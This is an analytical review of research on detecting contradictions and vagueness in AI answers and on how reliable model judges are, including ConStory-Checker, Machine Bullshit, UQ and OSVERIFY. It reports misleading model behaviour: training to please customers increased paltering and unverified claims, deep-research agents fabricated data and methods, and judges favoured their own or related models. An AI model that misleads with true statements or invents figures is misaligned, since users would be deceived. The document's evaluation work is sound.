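A contradiction in a fluent answer may be much subtler than "C is false". Tang and colleagues generated pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company reports. They planted one flaw in a single turn of one conversation in each pair. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

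Self-contradiction is one of seven flaw types. To create one, GPT-5.5 is instructed to shift a qualifier, so that a "primary factor" later becomes "one of several factors", or to say something whose implications conflict with an earlier turn. It must use different wording and not simply reverse the earlier claim. GPT-5.5 writes the two conversations separately, so a judge can't find the flaw by looking for the only sentence that differs.

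Ninety-six of the 132 planned contradictions passed the automatic checks. Tang and colleagues then ran 21 models as judges. The judges split on 94 of those 96 pairs, with at least one meeting all three requirements and at least one failing, so subtle contradictions almost always separated strong judges from weak ones. The judges split less often on pairs in which the assistant invented an answer, and were unanimous on 52 of those 156.

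The four lowest-ranked judges often labelled contradictions as evasion, meaning a reply that avoids the central point. That label may be better for some items. If an answer first calls something the primary factor and later calls it one of several factors, both statements can be true, because the second is only weaker. Under the strict definition, this is an unannounced retreat to a vaguer claim, not an internal contradiction. A reader of a long answer would still want to know about it, but a detector built to the strict definition should not flag it.

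The experiment also found that two models ranked higher as judges when they had planted the flaws themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it wrote and seventh on those Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. Opus ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. The other judges kept nearly the same order. These rankings cover all seven flaws, so the effect may be larger or smaller for contradictions. A developer who tests a detector on contradictions planted by the same model could easily overestimate how well it works.

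### Where contradictions fall in long stories

Li and colleagues studied much longer texts. They used 2,000 prompts to ask models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then ran ConStory-Checker on the stories with OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge. To measure the checker's accuracy, they had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted inconsistencies.

The checker found 550 of the planted errors, a recall of 55%, and 88% of the passages it flagged were planted errors. Two professional writers of web novels found only 17%. The comparison is unfair to the writers, who got through all 200 stories in two days for a dollar a story. If they worked eight-hour days, they had less than five minutes for each story. The result shows that hurried readers miss most inconsistencies, but careful readers might do much better.

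For each error the checker reported in ordinary stories, Li and colleagues recorded where the original fact appeared and where the text contradicted it, as a percentage of the story's length. The table gives the averages for the seven types of error they analysed this way.

| Type of error | Original fact | Contradiction | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places and distances | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% |
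| Dates and times | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| What a character remembers | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% |
| Numbers | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Rules of the fictional world | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% |
| Names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Narrator's point of view | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

In an 8,000-word story, a gap of 31% is about 2,500 words. A checker that compares only neighbouring paragraphs would miss a typical contradiction about places, though it would catch most slips in point of view. Only two of the seven average positions fall between 40% and 60% of the way through, where Li and colleagues write that contradictions cluster. The positions and gaps also cover only the errors that the study's checker found. If it misses distant contradictions more often than close ones, the true gaps are larger.

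The number of reported errors rose roughly in proportion to the length of the story. If every pair of statements were equally likely to contradict each other, doubling the length would have roughly quadrupled the errors. Perhaps most statements can conflict with only a few others, or perhaps the checker misses a larger share of contradictions in longer texts; the data are consistent with both explanations.

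In stories by two Qwen models, passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the average for the whole text, meaning that the model's choice of each next word was less certain. A detector with access to the model's word probabilities could compare the least certain passages first, but most people who read an AI answer have only the text.

Li and colleagues' nineteen subtypes of error include some that aren't strictly contradictions, such as abandoned plot elements and shifts in tone. When two statements conflict, they treat the later one as the error. That suits fiction, but in an argument the earlier statement may be the wrong one. They also can't distinguish a mistake from a surprise ending.

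### Unresolved contradictions in reasoning

AbductionBench examines contradictions that arose in models' reasoning without being planted. Salimi and colleagues asked eight models for the best explanation of some evidence, such as a diagnosis or the culprit in a detective story. One model split each written chain of reasoning into steps, and another, gpt-oss-120b, looked for steps whose claim the answering model later contradicted without acknowledging it.

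Chains that ended in a wrong answer had more of these contradictions from the first steps, often before the model had considered its final answer. Salimi and colleagues call this the earliest sign of an eventual error, but a reader couldn't use it as an early warning because the definition assigns each contradiction to the earlier of the two statements. A contradiction between steps 1 and 9 counts at step 1, even though nobody could notice it before step 9.

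It is also unclear how many of the flagged steps contain contradictions. Salimi and colleagues looked at samples of the judge's output and revised its instructions, but they didn't measure its accuracy systematically. Their worked example suggests that the category includes other kinds of flaws. In a mystery about a stolen book, the model blames the wrong person in its first sentence and never questions that choice. The researchers describe this as an unsupported premise, which would be a serious flaw but not a contradiction, because it doesn't involve two statements that can't both be true.

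In another detective story, the judge found three unresolved contradictions in four steps. The model had called Justin "a likely suspect" and then, without explanation, named Ed as the murderer. Suspecting Justin doesn't strictly rule out Ed's guilt, but the answer plainly doesn't follow from the reasoning. If a judge counts such jumps as contradictions, its count may well predict wrong answers, but a high count won't show that the text contradicts itself.

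### Length, distance and model size

The four recent experiments differ in almost every respect.

| Experiment | Text | Distance between the statements | Kind of clash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | Logic puzzle of eight or more statements | A few lines and two steps of inference | A statement denies what the rules imply | 0% to 72.5% correct, depending on the model |
| Tang and colleagues | Conversation of several turns | At least one turn | Shifted qualifier or conflicting implication | Judges split on 94 of 96 pairs |
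| Li and colleagues | Stories, often thousands of words long | On average 5% to 31% of the story | Mostly dates, places, numbers and names | Recall 55%, precision 88% on planted errors |
| Salimi and colleagues | Written chains of reasoning | Anywhere in the chain | Any clash the model never acknowledges | More in wrong chains, with no verified labels |

Being told to look for contradictions may matter more than the length of the text. When instructed to look for them, o4-mini found over half of the errors in stories, while several models given no such instruction found none in logic puzzles a dozen lines long. Because the instructions differed, these results don't show that long texts are no harder than short ones.

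None of these experiments varied the distance between contradictory statements while holding the kind of contradiction constant. Islam and colleagues planned to vary the number of irrelevant rules from 1 to 128, which would have moved the contradictory statements farther apart. But they stopped testing a model once its accuracy fell below 95%, and fourteen of the sixteen models never got past one irrelevant rule. Only the two large instruction-tuned models went through the full range, and they scored zero from the start, so their accuracy could not fall.

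Larger models weren't consistently better either. In the logic puzzles, reasoning models with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters tied at 72.5%, while one with 14 billion scored 52.5%. In RankJudge's overall ranking, Gemma 4 31B came ahead of Qwen3.5 397B. The weakest judges there were much worse than the best, but parameter count alone doesn't explain the order. The logic puzzle experiment didn't test any leading commercial models, so its results don't show how well those models detect clashing premises.

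### What planted contradictions leave out

Researchers who plant a contradiction in a text know where it is, but they also guarantee that there is something to find. A model that answered "Indeterminate" to every puzzle would have scored 100% on the contradictory ones. Li and colleagues' test stories contained five errors each on average, and a method with 88% precision on those stories could have far lower precision on texts with few errors.

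The figures imply that the checker raised about 72 flags that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story. If it kept the same rates on 100 AI answers, 20 of which contained one contradiction each, it would find 11 contradictions and raise 36 false alarms, for a precision of 23%. This is only an illustration, because some of the 72 flags may have marked real errors that nobody planted. In ordinary stories by GPT-5, the checker reported 0.09 errors per story, so its false-alarm rate there must have been much lower. The share of those reports that were correct is unknown.

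A planted contradiction is also easy to separate from its surroundings. If an editor changes a character's age on page 9, restoring the old number repairs the story. In a failed argument, the contradiction can be a symptom of a proof that doesn't reach its conclusion. For example, deleting "with C = log₂ n" from the card-game answer removes the contradiction but leaves the error. A detector trained on edited texts might learn to spot the sentence that doesn't belong, but a failed proof may contain no such sentence.

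A detector has to do the halving itself to find that error. Halving gives a bound of 24 moves for 8 cards and 64 for 16, so C would have to be 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. Neither number appears in the text, so a program that only compares stated claims has nothing to compare with line 5. The referee who refuted two of Momus's inequalities in June also had to derive the conflict.

The logic puzzles come closest to this, since a model must derive that C is true before it can notice the contradiction. Researchers could make them harder by denying the tenth or fiftieth link of a long chain instead of the second. Most of the models followed chains of 128 rules without contradictions, so a drop in accuracy would be informative, provided the prompt asked about consistency and some chains had no contradiction. In a real argument, a reader also has to guess which of the many consequences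 are worth working out.

Contradictions that experts had marked in failed research proofs would provide better evidence about open problems. The First Proof reports describe few of them, so collecting enough would require many proofs, and specialists would have to record contradictions even in solutions they had rejected for other reasons. In philosophy or policy, they would also have to agree on whether a word such as "freedom" means the same thing in both passages.

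One story in AbductionBench contains an apparent contradiction that seems unintended. It introduces the suspect Homer as a janitor and later calls him the victim's financial adviser. Gemini 3.8 Flash noticed and tried to reconcile the two descriptions. The judge gave that step the lowest score, which is for steps that assert something false, unsupported or misleading. Salimi and colleagues attribute the score to the model's confusion over Homer's two roles.

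## Measuring vagueness and untestable claims

Answers about scientific theories, philosophical questions, forecasts or research strategies often contain no proof and don't need one, so a reader can't find their weak points by looking for a missing derivation. Checking for contradictions doesn't help either when an answer makes no definite claims. Measuring how vague these answers are therefore requires choosing something else to count.

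A measure of vagueness could look at least at four things: hedging words such as "may", specific details such as names and numbers, claims that someone could check today, and claims that nothing could refute. A very vague paragraph does badly on all four, so they are easy to confuse, but they can give different results when a writer makes a definite claim.

### One answer at three levels of commitment

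Nobody has settled why people yawn. Suppose a model gives one of these answers:

> A. Yawning may reflect a deep balance between body and mind. Some people could depend on this balance more than others, and its benefits emerge in each person's own way.
>
> B. Yawning cools the brain. People therefore yawn more when they are warm.
>
> C. Yawning probably cools the brain. There is a 60% chance that, by the end of 2030, a published trial with at least 500 people will find that they yawn at least 20% more often at 30 °C than at 20 °C.

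| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging expressions | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Numbers, names and dates | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claims that someone could check today | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claims that nothing could refute | 3 | 0 | 0 |

No evidence could count against answer A, because it gives no way to measure the "balance" and any pattern of benefits would fit "each person's own way". Answer B makes two claims that a reader could compare with existing studies, but it doesn't define "warm", so if a trial found no effect, a defender could say the volunteers weren't warm enough. Answer C rules out most excuses of that kind.

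C still scores close to A on the hedge count. B scores higher than C on the count of checkable claims, because nobody can check a forecast about 2030 yet. C ranks first only on the count of details, and it would rank first even if the model had picked all six numbers at random.

The fourth count comes closest to Popper's idea that a claim's content lies in what it rules out. It is also the hardest to automate, because a program has to generate possible outcomes and check whether any would count against the claim.

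### Why hedging isn't vagueness

Hedging is the easiest of the four to detect. In a competition called the CoNLL-2010 shared task, teams built programs to find uncertain sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. For the biology papers, a second part of the task was to mark which words each hedge applied to. In "yawning cools the brain and may prevent drowsiness", for example, "may" applies only to the second claim. A program that collects facts from papers can use these marks to leave out claims that the writers only suggested.

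The competition tested whether programs could find expressions of uncertainty, which are often a virtue in an answer to an open problem. "60% likely by 2030" is hedged but testable. One outcome can't refute the 60%, since events with a 40% chance happen often, but it can count for or against the forecaster. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If someone makes many 60% forecasts and 60% of the events happen, their average score is 0.24, slightly better than if they had said 50% each time.

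"May" can't be scored this way because it is compatible with any probability above zero. A forecast can also be precise about the wrong thing. If nobody runs the trial in answer C by 2030, the forecast fails, but we learn nothing about yawning.

### What claim checkers leave out

Fact-checking programs for long answers, such as FActScore and SAFE, usually split the text into small claims, search for evidence on each one, and report the share that the evidence supports. VeriScore, from 2024, extracts only claims that a search could verify and skips sentences that contain none, such as advice or opinions.

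Skipping those sentences makes sense for a measure of factual accuracy, but as a result vague text doesn't lower the share of supported claims. Answer A contains nothing to check, so its share would be zero out of zero. If the model added "people often yawn after seeing someone else yawn", the share would become one out of one, or 100%, although the answer would be just as vague about why people yawn.

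SAFE and VeriScore reduce this problem by also scoring answers on the number of supported claims, up to a target. Their F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of claims that are supported and R is the number of supported claims divided by the target, capped at 1. Suppose the target is 20 and an answer has 10 claims, six of them supported. Then P is 0.6, R is 0.3 and the score is 0.4. Adding ten trivial facts, such as "people open their mouths when they yawn", raises both P and R to 0.8, which doubles the score to 0.8 without improving the explanation.

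If an answer to an open problem proposes something new, no source supports its central claim, so a checker of this kind will count the claim as unsupported or ignore it. The model could then score at least as well by leaving the claim out.

A newer approach is to detect invented details while the model is still writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to flag made-up names, dates and citations. They focused on these details because each has a clear place in the text, while a claim may be complete only at the end of a sentence. They created the training labels by having Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them.

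This training works against detecting vagueness. Obeso and colleagues treated every word outside a labelled detail as sound, so "a deep balance between body and mind" would count as good text. They also asked the models for as many specific details as possible, which suited their purpose but produced few vague answers to learn from. They counted a detail as invented when Claude found too little information about it, so a new term or result could be wrongly labelled as invented.

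*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into eleven types, which separate contradictions within an answer from claims about real people or things that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove. Such claims may still be testable. No source can confirm the forecast in answer C today, but a trial could settle it. None of the types covers vague statements. Two annotators agreed in 80.56% of cases, but they were checking whether a planted error fitted its definition, which is easier than finding errors in ordinary answers.

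### Four kinds of machine bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, applied the idea to language models and tested for four kinds:

- *Empty rhetoric* is fluent text without substance, such as praise for a red car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- *Weasel words* avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help in some cases".
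- *Paltering* uses true statements to mislead, for example by describing a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risks.
- *Unverified claims* are confident statements without evidence.

These categories don't match the four counts in the table. A judge could flag answer A for empty rhetoric and weasel words and answer B for unverified claims. It might even flag answer C for "probably", because the instructions for the model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, list qualifiers such as "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words.

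The researchers wrote 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant, most of which recommend a product or give advice. They also used an existing set of shopping conversations in which the assistant knows a product's features but the customer sees only its price. They compared Llama models on these conversations before and after RLHF, which trained the models to satisfy customers. The next table gives the reported increase in each kind of bullshit after training, that kind's estimated effect on how well the customer's purchase turned out, and two measures of agreement from a separate study with human raters. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

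| Kind | Increase after training | Effect on the purchase after training | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge against human majority (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | +0.08 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | +0.04 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.89 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.53 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The two kinds closest to vagueness, empty rhetoric and weasel words, did no measurable harm to customers after the training. Paltering did the most harm, although it consists of true statements. A reader has to know what the assistant left out to recognise it. These results come from a shopping experiment, where customers lose money by believing something false. The experiment didn't measure other kinds of loss, such as the time a scientist loses by spending a month on an empty theory.

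In the rating study, 1,200 people judged 30 answers, with ten people deciding whether each answer contained a given kind of bullshit. For weasel words, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. The raters may have disagreed partly because they saw only the conversation, and not the defects that some assistants had been told about. Knowing about those defects would have helped them recognise paltering.

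The judge matched the majority verdict on weasel words for 25 of the 30 answers. The kappa of 0.21 implies that chance alone would have produced a match on about 79% of them, because nearly all the answers got the same verdict. The judge always matched the majority in the easiest cases, where at least 80% of the raters agreed with one another.

In a second study, 300 people read the judge's verdicts and reasons before responding, and 90% of their responses on weasel words agreed with the judge. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations probably influenced the participants. A persuasive explanation can therefore produce agreement on a category that people can't apply consistently on their own.

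In another experiment, the researchers told models to reason step by step before answering. The models used more empty rhetoric, with a rise of 20.9% for GPT-4o-mini, but most of them used fewer weasel words. A detector that counted only these hedges would have recorded an improvement in most of the models.

### Comparing what a model claims with what it believes

Liang and colleagues also propose a "Bullshit Index" that doesn't require anyone to recognise vague wording. The researchers ask a model whether a statement is true and record the probability it gives to "yes" as its belief, p. They then record whether the model claims in its answer that the statement is true, with y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. Over many statements, the index is

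BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y. If the model's claims follow its beliefs closely, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. A consistent liar also gets an index near 0, because r is near −1 and lying well requires attention to the truth. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs. The customer-satisfaction training raised the index by 0.285.

The index could be useful for open problems because it uses the probabilities a model assigns to statements and doesn't require knowing the right answer. But it describes a model's behaviour over many statements, so it can't identify a bad passage in one answer. It also needs clear yes-or-no claims, which vague answers don't supply. The researchers consider it best suited to simple assistant tasks and doubt that these probabilities fully capture a model's uncertainty.

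Some published figures also need correcting. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper lists a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but the formula gives an index of 0.52 for that correlation. The other correlations in the table don't match their indices either, and all of them would if the decimal point were one place further left.

### Vague passages in research reports

Deep-research agents search the web and write long reports, which are closer to long answers on open problems than sales conversations are. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINDER, a benchmark of 100 detailed research tasks, and DEFT, a list of 14 kinds of failure developed from about 1,000 reports.

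Vague language falls under the category "deficient analytical rigor", which accounts for 4.31% of the failures. The category also includes unjustified confidence and a failure to mention uncertainty, so the 4.31% doesn't show how often the reports were vague. In the example for this category, an agent had to analyse ten years of data on lending between Chinese banks. It presented general knowledge about financial networks as its findings, then claimed that its model could identify risks in advance.

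Other categories cover related faults. "Lack of analytical depth", at 11.09%, includes reports that name a method without explaining how it works. One mentioned a simulation for estimating uncertainty but never specified its probability distributions. "Redundant content piling", at 2.51%, includes a report on AI in schools that used the same policy guidelines in its methods, results and discussion.

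The most common failure, at 18.95%, was "strategic content fabrication", meaning invented methods, data and cases that make a report look scholarly. These claims are specific rather than vague. One essay on investors claimed that Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. Such figures for a private investor are generally not public, and Zhang and colleagues think the model probably made them up. A measure of specificity would give this sentence a high score, so training a model on such a measure could lead to fewer vague sentences but more invented numbers.

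The reported agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash and human experts is high, with alphas of 0.82 and 0.85 for reports from two agents. These figures don't measure how well the experts would agree with one another. They are also averages over broad groups of failures, and the group that includes vague language also includes fabrication.

### Grading philosophical arguments

In philosophy, even an expert with unlimited time may be unable to establish the right answer. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call a question *conceptual* if it has no accessible ground truth and no accepted method for settling it, but people can make progress on it by debating arguments. They suggest grading the arguments instead of the conclusions. People who disagree about utilitarianism, for example, may still agree that an objection to it is relevant and that the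 original text doesn't address it.

The dataset has 951 critiques of short position texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, two of which come close to measuring vagueness. *Clarity* is how unambiguous the critique is after careful reading, and *dead weight* is how much of it is unrelated to criticising the position. If a critique's clarity is very low, one scoring method ignores all its other ratings except the overall one, because raters can't reliably judge whether a critique is correct if they can't tell what it means.

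A critique can be clear and still have almost no value. One position text offers this as a derivation of a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave the critique full marks for clarity but at most 0.05 overall, because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral content comes from the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 missed this error and gave the critique 0.9 overall.

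The raters agreed less on the separate scores for strength and centrality than on the overall score. For a critique of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, four raters gave strength scores from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Some thought the objection was strong but concerned a side issue, and others thought it was weaker but more central. The researchers therefore multiply strength by centrality. These examples suggest that philosophers can agree on the quality of an argument, but two chosen examples are weak evidence, and the raters were collaborators who discussed their largest disagreements.

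Cooper and colleagues tested model judges on pairs of critiques of the same position. Cooper rated almost all the critiques herself. A judge's loss is zero if it ranks a pair in the same order as she did, and otherwise it is the difference between her two scores. The average loss was 0.080 for GPT-5 and 0.173 for random scores. Newer models generally did better, but letting the same model reason for longer made little difference. The test measures agreement with one philosopher, and a judge could partly succeed by recognising style, because most of the long critiques by the researchers were strong and many of those by models were weak.

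In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), researchers later used the dataset, with up to 747 critiques per model, to compare models before and after training. They didn't have the prompt behind the published results, so they wrote their own and warn that the losses from the two prompts aren't comparable. A judge's score on philosophical arguments therefore means little without the judge's exact instructions.

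Experts may agree more when they grade against specific criteria. *PRBench* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.589 between experts who judged whether answers to professional questions met each item on a written list. The kappa between models and experts ranged from 0.535 to 0.605, so the best models agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. Both kinds of agreement were far higher than the agreement on weasel words, but the raters, texts and statistics all differed, so the written criteria may not be the reason.

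Agreement among models is weaker evidence. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes model judges that assessed debates using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for conversation. The judges often agreed strongly, especially when they came from the same model family, but accuracy estimates based on their agreement didn't reliably match the official scores. The gap was largest for the maxim of quality, under which speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for.

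### When a vague answer is appropriate

People who read amateur theories often see the most extreme vagueness. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), an essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, is for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. It lists words that often appear in such theories, including "recursive", "quantum" and "coherence". In a comment, eggsyntax wrote that the problem is often "fuzzy descriptive claims" that imply nothing concrete about the world. This is one reader's experience, and the essay doesn't count cases.

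The essay advises readers to state a specific, testable, quantitative hypothesis and then run an experiment that could refute it. One commenter objected that much good science doesn't fit this pattern, because scientists collect observations before they have a hypothesis, and a theory can be valuable if it makes the same predictions as the leading one more simply. Eggsyntax mostly agreed but worried that people with empty theories would use any exception as an excuse. Similarly, a detector that requires a testable prediction from every answer will reject some useful early ideas, while one that allows exceptions will accept some empty ones.

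Vagueness is also appropriate when the question is unclear. "Is GPT-5 conscious?" has no single precise answer if people mean different things by "conscious". A model that picked one definition without saying so could give a precise, testable answer to a question the reader didn't ask. It would do better to name the unclear word, set out its main meanings and say what follows from each. Counting hedges doesn't distinguish appropriate vagueness from evasion. Liang and colleagues found weasel words in 36% to 83% of answers to questions about political opinions, depending on the model, but some of those questions may have had no firm answer.

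The critique of approval voting handles an unclear concept well. It opens with the concession that "approval" has no objective standard. In its example, Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Voting for both A and B seems the most honest choice, but if she is sure that C will lose and fears that B will beat A, she should vote only for A. The example shows that Alice has to vote strategically, without needing a definition of "approval". All four raters gave the critique at least 0.94 for clarity.

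## How well language models judge answers when the truth is withheld

Nobody can score a model judge on an open problem, because nobody knows which answers it should have accepted. Researchers therefore measure its precision and recall on problems with known answers, which they hide from the judge. They then use the same judge on open problems and assume it works about as well there.

### Five hundred unsolved questions

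UQ, released in August 2025, went through the whole procedure, from exam questions to unsolved ones. Nie and colleagues started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites. They kept those that were at least two years old and had enough views and votes but no answers, which left 33,916. Models then discarded questions that looked ill-defined, subjective or too easy, leaving 7,685. People chose the final 500 from these.

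Of the questions in UQ, 349 come from two mathematics sites and one for theoretical computer science. Another 35 come from a science-fiction site, where people often ask for help identifying a book from a half-remembered plot. The researchers removed every question with "why" in its title because such questions can be open-ended. UQ is therefore weak evidence about how well models judge explanations in science or philosophy. Some of its questions may be unsolved only because the right expert never saw them.

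### Three checks and several ways to vote

The plainest judge receives a question and an answer and has to say whether the answer is correct. Nie and colleagues also wrote three more specific checks:

- *Correctness* asks whether the answer is both accurate and complete.
- The *fact and logic check* looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors.
- *Cycle consistency* has the judge guess the question from the answer and compare its guess with the real question.

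Cycle consistency could catch an answer that solves an easier problem than the one asked. If a model proved only that S(n) ≤ n·log₂ n in the card game, a judge shown only the proof would probably guess that the question asked for that weaker bound. But the check can't detect the missing merge argument in line 4, because the original answer still addresses the right question.

A judge can repeat a check from scratch or reread its first verdict and revise it. An answer passes if most verdicts are positive or, under a stricter rule, if all are. The main pipeline runs cycle consistency, then the fact and logic check, then correctness, three times each, and an answer passes only if all nine verdicts are positive.

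### What a judge's approval was worth

The test used 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 100 from each of five models. The table gives results for seven of the 43 settings that Nie and colleagues tried.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain request | 13.26% | 90.77% |
| o3, plain request | 20.73% | 78.46% |
| o3, correctness check, five unanimous votes | 26.47% | 13.85% |
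| Debate among three models | 24.73% | 35.38% |
| o3, pipeline with three votes per check | 30.99% | 34.38% |
| o3, pipeline with five votes per check | 26.23% | 25.40% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both pipelines must accept | 40.00% | 24.62% |

The plain Claude judge had an accuracy of 21.6%. Its three figures together fit a test in which 65 of the 500 answers were correct and Claude accepted 59 of those, along with 386 of the 435 wrong ones. The base rate of correct answers was therefore 13.0%, compared with 13.3% among the answers Claude accepted, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

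The best setting accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, and missed the other 49 correct answers. Its accuracy was 85.4%, slightly below the 87% that a judge would get by rejecting every answer. Its precision was 40%, but a sample of 40 accepted answers is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 55%. The researchers picked this setting as the best of many on the same test, so its precision would probably be lower on new questions.

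The o3 pipeline did worse with more votes. With three votes per check, it accepted 71 answers, 22 of them correct. With five, it accepted 61, 16 of them correct, so the extra votes removed about six correct answers and only four wrong ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows that requiring more positive verdicts doesn't reliably raise precision. More votes won't remove a wrong answer that the judge accepts every time, but they may remove a correct answer that it occasionally rejects.

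One of the reported improvements may be smaller than it looks. Nie and colleagues write that their pipeline raised Claude's precision from 13.26% to 20%. But the accuracy, precision and recall for that run imply that about 18% of the answers were correct, not 13%. Either the run covered a different set of answers or one of the figures is wrong. If 18% is right, the answers Claude approved were only slightly more likely to be correct than the answers overall.

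A model's skill at answering questions only roughly predicted its skill at judging answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more of the exam questions correctly than o3 did, but o3 was the better judge.

### Judges that favour related models

To measure bias, Nie and colleagues compared the share of each model's answers that a judge accepted with the share that were correct. With simple prompts, every judge accepted too many answers, but which models benefited depended on the judge. Gemini favoured its own answers, Claude overrated every model's, and OpenAI's o-series models overrated one another's. The o3 pipeline removed most of this bias.

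Because of these differences, six judges of varying strength ranked the five answering models inconsistently. Gemini, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one judge, and some dropped several places under others. The o3 pipeline's ranking matched the true one, but the researchers could know this only because they had the exam's answers. On open problems, they would have had several conflicting rankings and no way to choose among them.

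When one model checks another's answer, approval from a model of the same family is weaker evidence than approval from an unrelated one, because related models may miss the same mistakes. Requiring o3 and Gemini to agree gave the highest precision in the test, but adding weak judges to a majority vote lowered precision.

### Results on the unsolved questions

Nie and colleagues then ran the o3 pipeline on eight models' answers to the 500 unsolved questions. It accepted 193 answers to 144 questions. OpenAI's o3-pro had the most accepted answers, with 75, and GPT-4o had none.

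Experts and some of the original askers checked answers that the pipeline had accepted for 91 questions. They found a correct answer to ten of the questions: six in mathematics and one each in physics, programming, statistics and old computers. In total, 11 of the 106 answers they checked were correct, or about 10%. Invented references were a common fault that the pipeline had missed. Its judges could not search the web.

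That 10% is far below the pipeline's 31% precision on the exam, but the checked answers are not a random sample. The researchers warn that wrong answers are over-represented among them, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. For the pipeline to reach 31% precision on all 193 accepted answers, about 49 of the 87 unchecked ones would have to be correct. This is possible, but it is over half, compared with a tenth of the checked answers.

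The pipeline accepted about 14% of the exam answers but only 5% of the answers to unsolved questions, so its false-positive rate must have fallen from about 11% to under 5%. Its precision probably fell too, because a much smaller share of those answers was correct. A judge's approvals can therefore become less reliable even when it accepts a smaller share of the wrong answers.

A smaller check gives a rough idea of that base rate. Reviewers read four models' answers to 25 of the unsolved questions and judged one of the 100 answers correct. The pipeline accepted that answer and two wrong ones. It agreed with the reviewers on all 75 answers from three of the models, but those answers were all wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed too. The reviewers also rated the pipeline's reasoning, and reading it may have influenced their verdicts.

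The experts who checked the 91 questions read only answers the pipeline had accepted. Their work therefore provides some evidence of the pipeline's precision but can't be used to estimate how many correct answers it rejected.

### Searching for errors, then checking each one

UQ's judges are 2025 models, all well behind current ones. OSVERIFY is a newer approach, from October 2026. Fan Nie was a lead researcher on both, but their aims differ. UQ's pipeline is designed to accept few wrong answers, even if it rejects most correct ones. OSVERIFY is designed to reject as many wrong answers as possible while rejecting at most a small share of correct ones, such as 5%. Nie and colleagues argue that OSVERIFY's aim suits research because correct answers are rare and rejecting one may lose a discovery.

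The method works in four steps:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and then splits each part again, so that there are up to seven overlapping pieces, including the whole.
2. For each piece, a model lists possible errors, with the full solution still in view.
3. Another copy of the model examines each proposed error on its own and labels it "not real", "minor" or "substantial". It votes sixteen times.
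4. OSVERIFY rejects the solution if any single error gets enough votes for "substantial".

Checking whether a particular step fails should be easier than searching twenty pages for an error. To test this, the researchers compared how well gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, did each task on research proofs. When it scored one correct and one incorrect proof, it ranked them correctly 68% of the time. When it scored one serious error and one that was harmless or imaginary, it did so 90% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because people labelled the proofs while GPT-6 Astra labelled the proposed errors.

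The main tests used gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini as judges. Nie and colleagues chose weaker models so that the judges could not reliably solve the problems themselves. In the baseline, called voting, the same model judged the whole solution sixteen times. The researchers also trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to tell substantial errors from the rest. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method accepted when it could reject at most 5% of the correct ones.

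| Problems | Judge | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Putnam competition | GPT-5 mini | 42% | 17% | – |
| Hard2Verify, competition problems | gpt-oss-120b | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| Hard2Verify, competition problems | GPT-5 mini | 17% | 14% | – |
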